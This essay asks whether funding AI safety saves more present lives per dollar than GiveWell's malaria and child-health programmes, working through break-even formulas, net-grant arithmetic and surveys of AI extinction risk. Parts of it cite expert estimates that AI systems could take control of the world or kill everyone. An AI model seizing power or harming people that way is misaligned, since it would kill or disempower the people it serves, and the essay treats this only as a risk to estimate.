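# Does AI risk outrank global health and poverty when only people alive now count?

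## What is being compared, and whose lives count?

Effective altruism is a movement of donors and researchers who try to find where money does the most good and send it there. Two of the causes its donors support are global health, chiefly cheap programmes that keep children in poor countries from dying, and AI safety, which is research and policy work to lower the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI. The usual argument for AI safety comes from longtermists, who give great weight to the far future and point out that human extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Donors who don't count those lives need to know whether AI safety still does more good than global health when the only benefit counted is preventing the deaths of people already alive.

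The philosopher Thornley opens *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* with a choice that shows how much depends on whose lives count. A donor can give $4,500 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out mosquito nets, and save one child, who lives another 70 years. Or the donor can give it to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent nuclear war, and raise the probability that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). If survival leads to a hundred quadrillion (10¹⁷) future lives of 70 years each, the second donation adds 700 years of life in expectation, compared with 70 for the first.

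If only people alive now count, reducing the risk by 10⁻¹⁶ saves less than a millionth of an expected life, since about eight billion people are alive. The nets save more than a million times as much. Thornley made up those figures for a philosophical purpose, so they are no guide to what such a gift achieves. If a gift reduced the risk by much more than 10⁻¹⁶, it could do more good than the nets even when only people alive now count.

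### One donor, two options

At $5,000 per life, a donor with $1 million would save 200 people, mostly infants and children under five. The $5,000 is a round figure within the $3,500 to $5,500 range in *Our Top Charities*, a list of programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Health programmes can represent anti-poverty giving as a whole because they are harder for AI risk work to beat. In *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, a 2021 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, Berger, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that the best health programmes were about ten times as valuable as giving cash to the world's poorest people.

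If the same $1 million goes to AI safety, it will almost certainly save nobody, because in nearly every possible outcome AI either kills people despite the gift or would not have killed them without it. The gift only slightly changes the odds. The expected number of lives saved is the number at stake multiplied by the change in probability. A gift that lowered the chance of eight billion deaths by one in 40 million would save 200 people in expectation, the same as the health programmes, and a donor who cares only about expected value would be indifferent between the two. Many people would prefer the 200 lives they can be fairly sure of saving.

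This donor's choice depends on what the marginal dollar would achieve, meaning the next dollar given on top of what others already spend. If the earliest money in AI safety paid for the best projects, its results are a poor guide to what another million would do. Berger said in 2021 that Open Philanthropy's longtermist team was spending well below its budget because it did not know where to put the money. That remark is five years old and covers more than AI, but it shows why the average result of past spending can mislead.

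People use "reducing the risk by 1%" to mean either a relative or an absolute reduction. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 10%, a relative reduction of 1% lowers it to 9.9%, while an absolute reduction of one percentage point lowers it to 9%. The absolute reduction is ten times as large here, and would be a hundred times as large if the risk started at 1%. The number of lives a gift saves depends on the absolute change. Because these changes are tiny, researchers often state them in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or 1 in 10,000, so the fall from 10% to 9.9% is ten basis points.

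### Three ways of leaving future people out

The strictest is the present-only view, which philosophers call presentism. It counts only people alive now, so it excludes a child born next year, and this reduces the value of both options. Some of the infants a health programme will reach next year have not been born yet, so a strict adherent would have to subtract them from the 200. The subtraction is probably small, since GiveWell passes on gifts to its main fund within six months. More strangely, a donor who still holds this view in ten years will care about millions of children they ignore today, and will wish the earlier gift had taken them into account.

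Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this restriction, adopting a perspective that "focuses on the interests of existing people" and leaving possible future generations for another paper. He asks when to launch superintelligence, not where to give money. His models often favour going ahead despite large risks because he counts the centuries of extra life that success might bring to people now living, so leaving out future people doesn't by itself make anyone more cautious about AI.

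Necessitarianism is somewhat wider. It counts everyone who will exist whatever we do, whether or not they have been born. Most children due in the first half of next year count, because their mothers are already pregnant. But each person grows from one particular egg and sperm, so a small change in the timing of a conception produces a different person, and a large donation changes many people's schedules. Read literally, necessitarianism therefore excludes many children conceived later, which brings it closer to counting only the present generation. Thornley distinguishes narrow versions, which accept this, from wide ones, which treat different possible people as counterparts. On a wide version, if a couple will have a child next year under either choice, that child counts, whoever it turns out to be.

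Suppose AI kills everyone in 2050. A wide necessitarian counts the twenty-year-olds who die, though none of them is alive today. They give no weight to the children who would have been born in 2051, because those children would exist only if the catastrophe didn't happen.

The puzzle about who comes to exist is known as the nonidentity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes one possible solution, which is to judge outcomes by total wellbeing rather than by whether a choice is bad for anybody in particular. But that seems to imply a duty to create happy people, which these donors wanted to avoid.

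The last restriction sets a cutoff date. In the version that the research group Rethink Priorities calls the "common-sense case", people living in the next 120 to 180 years all count equally, and nobody after that counts. A child born next year counts in full, and so may that child's grandchildren. This includes many more years of life than counting only people now alive. Bostrom rounds their average remaining life expectancy to 40 years, so they would lose about 320 billion years of life if everyone died tomorrow. A population of today's size, living on for 120 to 180 years, would have had between 960 billion and 1.4 trillion. The choice of restriction alone can make extinction three to four and a half times as bad, so an estimate made under one restriction does not carry over to another.

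Very few of the people described as near-termists, who give priority to benefits in the coming years or decades, hold any of these positions strictly. Berger told 80,000 Hours that few people seem to defend the idea that helping people sooner is better in itself, and that his team does not think about its work in terms of population ethics or discounting. He argues that donors can save a lot of lives, see what works, and do more of it. For instance, if a trial shows that a new generation of bed nets works better than the old one, donors can fund the new nets in the next round.

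*Can we agree on a better name than 'near-termist'?* (david_reinstein, 2022), an online discussion of the label, lists several other reasons for giving to the same causes. Some people hold a person-affecting view, on which bringing a happy person into existence has little or no value in itself, and also judge that the best way to help people sure to exist is to help them now. Others are unsure about that moral question, feel a special duty to their contemporaries, or doubt that anyone can reliably affect the far future. In a reply, Peter Wildeford called the label odd because some longtermists fear that AI will kill everybody within 15 years, while so-called near-termists fund deworming, whose benefits arrive over 20 to 50 years and so go partly to people not yet born. The present-only view is unusual even among committed person-affecting philosophers, since many of them think it matters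 whether future people have awful lives, even if it doesn't matter whether happy ones exist.

Counting only people alive now is a useful assumption here because it removes the largest and most disputed part of the case for AI safety, the value of future lives, and lets us examine what is left. The comparison also covers only human lives. Rethink Priorities modelled campaigns for hens and shrimp too, but those results vary widely with how much weight an animal's suffering gets, which is a separate argument.

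### The cost of saving a life through AI safety

Four quantities give the cost of saving one person now alive:

**cost per present life saved = C / (N × p × r)**

C is the money spent, N is the number of people alive, p is the chance that AI kills them, and r is the fraction of p that the money removes. The money therefore lowers the absolute risk by p × r and saves N × p × r people in expectation.

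Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 5% and that spending $1 billion on AI safety removes one thousandth of the danger. The risk then falls by 0.005 percentage points. Across eight billion people, that saves an expected 400,000 lives at $2,500 each, half the price of the health programmes. If the money removes only one ten-thousandth of the danger, the cost rises to $25,000 a life and the health programmes are far cheaper, and we can't observe which fraction is right.

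A donor can also run the sum backwards and ask how much AI safety would have to achieve to draw level. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion given to health saves 200,000 people. To save as many in expectation, AI safety must satisfy

**8 billion × p × r = 200,000**

so p × r must equal 0.000025. That is 0.25 basis points of absolute risk per $1 billion, or 1 chance in 40,000. At GiveWell's cheapest figure of $3,500 a life the bar rises to about 0.36 basis points, and at $5,500 it falls to about 0.23.

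The absolute reduction in risk needed to break even does not depend on how dangerous AI is. But that reduction, a quarter of a basis point, is harder to achieve when AI is less dangerous, because it is a larger share of the total risk.

| Chance that AI kills everyone (p) | Share of that chance which $1 billion must remove (r) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 part in 400 |
| 5% | 1 part in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 part in 4,000 |
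| 50% | 1 part in 20,000 |

The share r depends on C, but it usually rises less than proportionally, because a second billion is unlikely to remove as much as the first. "Per $1 billion" is best read as a rate at the current margin, which doesn't require anyone to spend a full $1 billion.

N is not fixed either. About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's figure, or some 62 million a year, so far fewer of today's eight billion people would still be alive if the catastrophe came in twenty years. The formula also assumes that the catastrophe kills everybody. If it killed five billion people, the break-even would be 0.4 basis points. The formula also gives every life the same weight, regardless of age. If we count years of life instead, using the 70 further years in Thornley's example for a child saved from malaria and Bostrom's 40 for the average person, the break-even rises to about 0.44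 basis points. None of these corrections changes the break-even by as much as a factor of ten, and disagreement about r can easily be larger than that.

### Measuring a quarter of a basis point

The break-even derived above is a risk reduction of one in 40,000, or 0.25 basis points, per $1 billion. That number is too small to judge by intuition, and the money might do nothing or do harm. Rethink Priorities built twelve scenarios for spending on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In one of the more conservative scenarios, a successful project reduces the risk by 0.5 to 5 basis points per $1 billion, up to twenty times the break-even. But the project has only a 20% chance of changing the risk, and if it does, a 45% chance of making it worse. The expected reduction is about 0.2 basis points, slightly below the break-even. Other scenarios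 that Rethink Priorities thinks possible reach about 7 basis points. The scenarios cover all existential risks over the next 120 to 180 years, so they only loosely match AI deaths among people now living. All of these effects are model assumptions that nobody has observed.

It is hard to see how anyone could measure how much AI safety spending reduces the risk. GiveWell can point to many studies that compare people who got nets or medicine with people who did not, but there is only one world in which to observe whether AI kills the people in it. If they survive, no one will be able to tell whether a particular grant made the difference. Suppose a trial could be run on many worlds, with a 10% risk in the untreated ones and $1 billion spent on AI safety in each of the others. To detect a reduction of 0.0025 percentage points with the usual statistical confidence, the trial would need more than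 two billion worlds in each group.

This doesn't favour health by default. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks $1 billion would remove one hundredth of it expects the risk to fall by ten basis points, which is forty times the break-even reduction. No experiment can show them to be wrong.

Some work on AI risk produces results that people can check. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Berger, pointed out that researchers who try to make existing AI systems follow instructions learn fairly quickly whether they have fixed a particular fault. Berger agreed, called the work awesome, and said that his colleague Ajeya Cotra hoped to find and fund more people to do it. But to estimate how many basis points of risk a fix removes, a donor has to judge how likely the fault was to end in mass death and whether somebody else would have fixed it anyway.

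## What does it cost to save a life through global health?

The range of $3,500 to $5,500 per life covers the four programmes GiveWell recommends most highly. The table gives each programme's average cost per life saved across the grants GiveWell directed in 2022–2024, along with the corresponding break-even for AI safety.

| Programme | Cost of the treatment | Cost per life saved | Break-even, in basis points per $1 billion |
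|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 | 0.36 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 | 0.31 |
| Cash for parents who get infants vaccinated | $146 per infant | $4,500 | 0.28 |
| Mosquito nets | $6 per net | $5,500 | 0.23 |

Each treatment is cheap, but saving a life is expensive because most of the children treated would have survived anyway. The evidence for the cheapest programme, vitamin A, is slightly weaker than for the other three. GiveWell calls it "very strong" rather than "exceptionally strong" because the results of vitamin A trials are less consistent.

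People still cite older figures. The $4,500 in Thornley's example, also used in many forum posts from 2022, matches GiveWell (2021)'s average for grants to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2020. Another older figure, a range of $3,000 to $5,500, comes from GiveWell (2024). GiveWell generally expects the cost of saving a life to rise, but its published averages have both risen and fallen. For nets, the cost rose from $4,500 in 2020 to an average of $5,500 over 2022–2024, while for malaria medicine it fell from $5,000 in 2022 to an average of $4,000 over 2022–2024.

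The cost of saving a life can differ greatly between countries, which an average doesn't show. According to GiveWell (2021), two grants for the same malaria medicine had estimated costs, as of March 2020, of $2,000 per life saved in Burkina Faso and $8,000 in Chad.

### A million dollars' worth of nets

In December 2024, GiveWell recommended a $96 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for about 35 million mosquito nets in Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Nigeria and Zambia. The table traces $1 million of the grant in Nigeria, using figures from GiveWell's write-up, *Against Malaria Foundation*.

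| Step | Estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for each child under five reached | $20.20 | Net prices, delivery costs and surveys of net use |
| Children reached | 49,500 | Arithmetic |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | Judgement from sparse data |
| Extra children under nets | 38,500 | Arithmetic |
| Years of protection | 1.2 | Studies of how nets wear out |
| Yearly malaria death rate among children under five | 0.68% | Statistical models, adjusted by judgement |
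| Reduction in those deaths | 55% | Randomised trials, adjusted for local conditions |
| Child deaths averted | about 170 | Arithmetic |

A net costs less than $5 to buy and deliver, yet GiveWell pays about $20 to reach one small child. Older people sleep under many of the nets, and some households don't use theirs. The deaths averted come from multiplying the later rows:

**38,500 × 1.2 × 0.0068 × 0.55 ≈ 170**

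That is about $5,875 per child's life saved. The nets also protect older children and adults. GiveWell expects the whole grant to avert about 17,000 deaths among children under five and 10,000 among older people. If the ratio is the same in Nigeria, $1 million averts a total of about 270 deaths.

GiveWell lowers its estimate of deaths averted by 4% for factors specific to the charity and by 15% for "funging", its word for money that displaces what another funder would have paid. It puts the chance of displacement in Nigeria at 20%, but takes off only 15% because the other funder would spend the money it saved on something else useful. That leaves about 220 deaths averted, at roughly $4,500 each. GiveWell's fuller model gives $4,300.

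GiveWell gives two figures for the share of children who would have had a net anyway. Its summary calculation for Nigeria uses 22%, but elsewhere the same write-up gives 15%. With 15%, the same $1 million would avert about 190 child deaths before adjustments instead of 170.

### How much of the price is measured?

The effect of nets on deaths has the best evidence. GiveWell relies mainly on a Cochrane review of 23 randomised trials, published by Pryce and colleagues in 2018. An older summary by Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, cites a Cochrane estimate of 5.53 deaths averted per 1,000 children protected for a year. GiveWell's figures for Nigeria imply 3.7 per 1,000, about a third lower. GiveWell uses current local death rates and also adjusts for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, an adjustment listed in the *Guide to interpreting this cost-effectiveness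 analysis* that comes with its spreadsheet.

In most of the places where GiveWell funds nets, nobody counts malaria deaths directly, because many children die without a doctor establishing the cause. GiveWell instead combines models from two international bodies and adjusts them for the district. When it added a second set of mortality estimates for Chad, its figure for malaria deaths there rose by 72%. GiveWell says it doesn't fully understand why its sources disagree.

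Uncertainty about the Nigerian death rate affects the cost of saving a life more than the remaining doubt about the net trials does. GiveWell's 25th to 75th percentile range for the death rate is 0.34% to 1.02%. Saving a life would cost about $8,600 at the lower rate and about $2,900 at the higher one. The equivalent range for the effect of nets, a reduction of 44% to 66%, gives a narrower range of costs, from about $5,400 down to $3,600.

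GiveWell recently tried to check its model against what happened in the DRC. Net campaigns reach Congolese provinces at different times, which let GiveWell compare children born shortly after a campaign with children born shortly before one, while allowing for the general decline in child mortality. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that mortality was 1.3 percentage points lower among children born in the year after a campaign, a 16% relative fall. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3, so for that group alone the data are compatible with no effect.

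GiveWell jointly tested all the groups born after a campaign and found that chance was an unlikely explanation for the fall (p = 0.021). The fall is close to 14%, the most GiveWell's model would predict. This supports the model somewhat, but the survey is too noisy to confirm a particular cost per life saved. An independent researcher has repeated the analysis, and GiveWell is reviewing the results.

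The survey was more informative about how quickly nets wear out. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that more than 80% of infants slept under a net just after a campaign. That share fell to about 50% after two years and about 20% after three. Part of GiveWell's next grant therefore pays for more frequent campaigns in up to five provinces.

That grant, approved in May 2026, was the largest in GiveWell's history. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the $276 million will avert about 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. GiveWell estimates that the money does 16 times as much good as its benchmark, which is based on giving cash to poor people. Although the programme has 23 randomised trials behind it, the estimate has a wide, roughly fourfold range, from 5.4 to 20.8 times the benchmark. If the number of lives saved varies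 in proportion, the cost per life could be anywhere from $3,200 to $12,200, and the break-even for AI safety would fall from 0.39 to 0.10 basis points per $1 billion as that cost rises.

### Counting years instead of lives

Counting years of life instead of lives raised the break-even earlier from 0.25 to 0.44 basis points per $1 billion. But that calculation treated everyone saved by a net as a small child with 70 years left. In the four-country grant, 10,000 of the 27,000 people saved are older. If they have 40 years left on average, the years gained per life saved are

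**(17 × 70 + 10 × 40) / 27 ≈ 59**

The break-even is then 0.37 basis points. Seventy years may also be too high for a child in the DRC, where GiveWell estimates that 8.4% of children die before their fifth birthday. If the children gain 60 years instead, the average gain falls to about 53 years and the break-even to 0.33 basis points. Changing the unit improves the case for nets by a third to a half, leaving aside any effect advanced AI might have on lifespans. This improvement is much smaller than the uncertainty about malaria deaths.

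Some comparisons use DALYs, the years of healthy life lost to death or illness. Rethink Priorities estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation averts 19.1 DALYs per $1,000, or about $52 per DALY. At $5,500 per life saved, this would mean about 105 DALYs for each death averted, more years than a child could expect to live. So the estimate must either include other benefits or assume a lower cost per life. A comparison that takes the cost of nets in DALYs from one source and the benefits of AI safety in lives from another can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

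### Cash transfers and other poverty programmes

GiveWell compares programmes by giving each kind of benefit a weight, rather than only counting lives or years. The unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Averting the death of a child under five has a weight of 116, so GiveWell treats it as equal in value to doubling the consumption of 116 people for a year.

The weights can also be used to price poverty programmes. In the Nigerian example, before adding other benefits, GiveWell values the child deaths averted at about six times as much as giving the same money away as cash. At $5,875 per death averted, a donor would have to give away about $35,000 in cash to do as much good as saving one child. AI safety would then match cash transfers if $1 billion lowered the risk by about 0.035 basis points, a seventh of the reduction needed to match health programmes that save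 a life for $5,000. AI safety could therefore do more good per dollar than cash transfers but less than nets.

The $35,000 figure depends on a moral judgement about the value of saving a child's life and on an estimate of how much good cash does. If saving a child were worth half as many units, the figure would fall to about $18,000. If cash did three times as much good as GiveWell's benchmark assumes, it would fall to about $12,000. Nets would still be more cost-effective than cash in both cases.

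Nets are also partly a poverty programme. GiveWell estimates that each case of childhood malaria averted raises a person's adult income by 0.6% over 40 working years. It bases this on two studies of incomes after malaria eradication in the Americas and India, so the evidence is much less direct than the trials on deaths. Higher incomes make up about 30% of the benefits in the Nigerian example. When GiveWell includes them, along with the older people saved and its other adjustments, it estimates that nets there have 15 times the value of cash. A comparison with AI safety that counts only deaths leaves out these income gains.

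GiveWell has found less to fund among programmes that aim directly to raise incomes. These programmes, which it calls livelihoods, received 3% of the money it directed in 2025, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. But GiveWell only recently decided to hire a dedicated officer for this area, so the small share may partly reflect how little it had looked for such programmes.

Ordinary health spending also costs much more per life saved than the programmes GiveWell favours. GiveWell estimates that the average programme of the Global Fund, the world's largest malaria funder, is about five times as cost-effective as giving people cash. If the benefits came in the same mix as in the Nigerian example, saving a life would cost about $13,000.

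### What the next dollar buys after the aid cuts

All these prices describe grants that GiveWell has already made, and the next dollar may buy less. In GiveWell's illustration, a charity can save lives for $5,000 each with its first $1 million and for $8,000 each with the next $2 million. The average over the $3 million is about $6,700 per life, but someone who gives after the first million pays $8,000 per life.

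GiveWell's minimum standard for new grants gives some idea of what it costs to save the next life. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered programmes at least eight times as good as its benchmark, though its grants averaged about 16 times. By May 2026 the minimum had fallen to six times. A programme at that minimum with the same mix of benefits as the big Congolese grant would save a life for about $11,000. The break-even for AI safety would then be 0.11 basis points per $1 billion, less than half the figure at $5,000 a life. The next dollar may well go to something better than the minimum, so $11,000 is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

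Giving directly to the Against Malaria Foundation doesn't necessarily avoid this. If GiveWell would have paid for the same nets anyway, the gift frees GiveWell's money for the next programme on its list, so the donor has in effect paid for that programme.

More money has recently become available for these opportunities. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest institutional donor to GiveWell's recommendations, raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as a one-off surge. GiveWell expects its own grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $427 million in 2025.

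Cuts to foreign aid have had the opposite effect by leaving programmes without money. In early 2025, governments and charities faced stop-work orders, frozen payments and cancelled projects. GiveWell made 25 grants worth $53 million to meet urgent needs that year, with more than half of the money going to malaria prevention. It also paid for three million rapid malaria tests to cover a last-minute shortage in Nigeria.

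Some of the funding gaps later closed. In April 2025 GiveWell offered about $3.2 million so that malaria medicine campaigns in six African countries could start preparing while US money was frozen. GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps* records that the US money came back in time everywhere except Cameroon. GiveWell had made part of its support recoverable, which limited how much it would lose if the US money returned.

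It is hard to say whether the cuts have made it cheaper or more expensive to save another life. If another funder withdraws, fewer children would get a net without the donor's money, so each net the donor buys does more good. But the donor may also have to pay for the lorries and staff needed to deliver the nets, which the other funder used to cover. GiveWell's Nigerian estimate dates from before the cuts and covers states that depended on the President's Malaria Initiative, the US government programme whose funding was later reduced.

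The Congolese grant, made after the cuts, costs a similar $4,100 per life saved, but the DRC also has a higher malaria death rate than Nigeria. Without the grant, GiveWell expected about 16 of the country's 26 provinces to have no net campaign in 2027–2029. It attributes this to a Global Fund rule that caps each country at 10% of the fund's malaria money. So not all large gaps in malaria funding come from the recent cuts.

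The forum post *givewell just announced the biggest grant in its history* argues that the Against Malaria Foundation still has good uses for more money after a grant of $276 million, because the grant covers only one country for three years. GiveWell's accounts suggest that money isn't the only limit on its giving. It raised $616 million in 2025 and directed $427 million, partly because it likes to start each year with enough money for that year's grants.

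The number of malaria deaths also limits how many lives can be saved at this cost. Malaria kills about 610,000 people a year. At $4,100 a life, $1 billion would avert about 240,000 deaths, or 40% of one year's total. A few hundred million dollars more each year could plausibly go to nets and medicine at close to the current cost per life, but several billion could not, because the extra money would soon have to go to places with less malaria or to other diseases.

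## How likely is AI to kill people now alive, and when?

The cost of saving a present life through AI safety depends on p, the chance that AI kills the people now alive. The best-known recent surveys measure something slightly different. The main survey of AI researchers combines extinction with outcomes that everybody might survive, and the main panel of forecasters considers disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity. A donor has to estimate p from those answers.

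### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

AI Impacts, a research group, has polled AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording is from the previous round, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The median was 5% in 2023.

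The researchers disagree widely. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of them said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. The mean is far above the median because a minority gave very high answers.

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about a tenth replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at such venues. In December 2024, when the survey was answered, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly, but opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. The samples and questions differ, so this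 is only weak evidence that researchers have become more worried.

The main AI Impacts question has no deadline, so a researcher who expects a catastrophe in 2200 could answer 50% without expecting AI to kill anyone now alive. AI Impacts gives some respondents a version that says "within a hundred years". Each of the question's three versions had a median answer of 5% or 10% in 2023, according to its *FAQ*. Even a hundred years is a long time for a donor who counts only people now alive, because most of them will have died of other causes by then.

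Two older estimates are still cited. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the following century at 1 in 10. The median estimate in AI Impacts' 2022 survey was 5%.

A survey from May and June 2026 gives clearer deadlines and death tolls. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its panel's estimates of the chance that AI causes a disaster that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median AI expert said 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate short-range predictions, said 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. These figures appear in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

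The panel also gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The 10% figure is about twice the headline estimate, and is a better starting point for a donor who expects rapid progress.

The institute's earlier Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, also covered extinction. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' median forecasts were a 2.1% chance by 2100 of an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% for the same kind of disaster, compared with 5% from the 2026 panel, but they were a different group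 of experts, so the drop doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

The institute then brought together 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The organisers chose people who strongly disagreed, so these figures don't show the range of opinion in the field.

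| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI disaster killing over 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
| Superforecasters | May–June 2026 | AI disaster killing over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.4% |
| Superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
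| Concerned experts | April–May 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics | April–May 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 0.12% |

### Estimates by named people

One estimate from September 2026 comes close to a value for p. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). The estimate is specifically about death, covers everyone and applies to a period that most people now alive would otherwise live through. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". But he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn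 Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

Many other well-known figures aren't estimates of death. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of ...", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) restates his view as a 25% chance of human extinction. Anyone who used that 25% in a cost-effectiveness calculation would be assuming that every civilisation-scale disaster kills everyone.

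*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates that run from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe. The safety researcher Paul Christiano has warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Losing control of AI could lead to mass death, but the probability of mass death has to be estimated separately.

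People who work on AI safety also tend to give high estimates. In interviews filmed by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the odds of extinction at about even, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series.

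### An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone

A permanent loss of humanity's potential counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. Suppose AI systems took control of the world and left eight billion people alive and fed but powerless. A longtermist might consider this nearly as bad as extinction because humanity would never recover. A donor who counts only deaths would give it no weight, although the people living through it might also lose a great deal.

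A disaster can also kill most people now alive without being an existential catastrophe. If an engineered plague killed seven billion people and the survivors rebuilt civilisation over two centuries, humanity would have kept its potential. But if only people alive now count, the plague would be almost as bad as extinction.

Killing everybody is harder than destroying civilisation because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people live far apart, depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees and might adapt after institutions fail. An AI-driven process that wrecked the world's institutions would therefore need another way to kill the survivors. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still thinks the most likely outcome of building superhuman AI is "literally everyone on the planet dying" (Scripps News, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse,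 according to some researchers*). In the same article, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, says that building a virus involves many delicate steps and that one mistake would probably ruin the result. His objection is weaker if a future AI can make many attempts, and it doesn't cover other ways of killing people.

A calculation from an online discussion among effective altruists shows how much this matters. It starts with an 80% chance that people now alive will see artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do any intellectual work as well as people can. It then assumes a 5% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives, and a 10% chance that such a catastrophe means extinction:

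**80% × 5% × 10% = 0.4%**

Without the last factor, the answer would be 4%. Including it reduces expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive from 320 million to 32 million. Any given relative reduction in the risk therefore saves a tenth as many present lives, even though the chance of existential catastrophe is the same.

The 80% seems reasonable by forecasters' standards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the same probability from superforecasters, with a median year of 2047. The 10% is harder to check, but the 2022 tournament gives a rough comparison. Its superforecasters gave median probabilities of 0.38% for extinction from AI and 2.1% for an AI disaster killing a tenth of humanity, which implies that about 18% of such disasters would end in extinction. For disasters from all causes, the medians in *Announcing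 "Forecasting Existential Risks"* imply 30% for experts and 11% for superforecasters. These comparisons are limited because dividing one median by another is crude, and because the tournament defined catastrophes by deaths, which excludes some existential catastrophes. Someone who expects a hostile superintelligence to kill everyone would choose a number far above 10%.

A participant in the discussion raised a better objection, which is that the calculation gives no weight to people who die in catastrophes short of extinction. Suppose those catastrophes kill a fifth of humanity on average. The expected share of people killed in an existential catastrophe is then

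**10% + 90% × 20% = 28%**

and expected deaths rise from 32 million to about 90 million. The distinction between catastrophe and death would then reduce the present-only value by a factor of 3.6 instead of ten.

The institute's sceptics gave existential catastrophe from AI only a 0.12% chance, but gave a 1% chance to more than 60% of humanity dying within some five-year period before 2100. The concerned group gave that second outcome a 32% chance. The reported wording of the second question doesn't restrict the deaths to AI, so nuclear war and pandemics may account for part of the difference between the sceptics' two figures. Still, their 0.12% probably understates how many deaths they expect from AI among people now alive, because some disasters that kill most people would not count as existential.

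### Why the date matters

The later an AI catastrophe happens, the fewer people now alive it would kill, because more of them will already have died of something else. Those still living would also have fewer years left to lose. We can estimate both effects from Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years. That average would result if the number of today's eight billion people still living fell in a straight line to zero over 80 years. On that assumption, the loss to people alive today if AI kills everyone is as follows.

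| Catastrophe happens | Today's people still alive | Average years each has left | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 billion | 40 | 320 billion |
| In 10 years | 7 billion | 35 | 245 billion |
| In 20 years | 6 billion | 30 | 180 billion |
| In 50 years | 3 billion | 15 | 45 billion |

Because the number of people and the years each has left shrink in the same proportion, the life-years at stake after t years are

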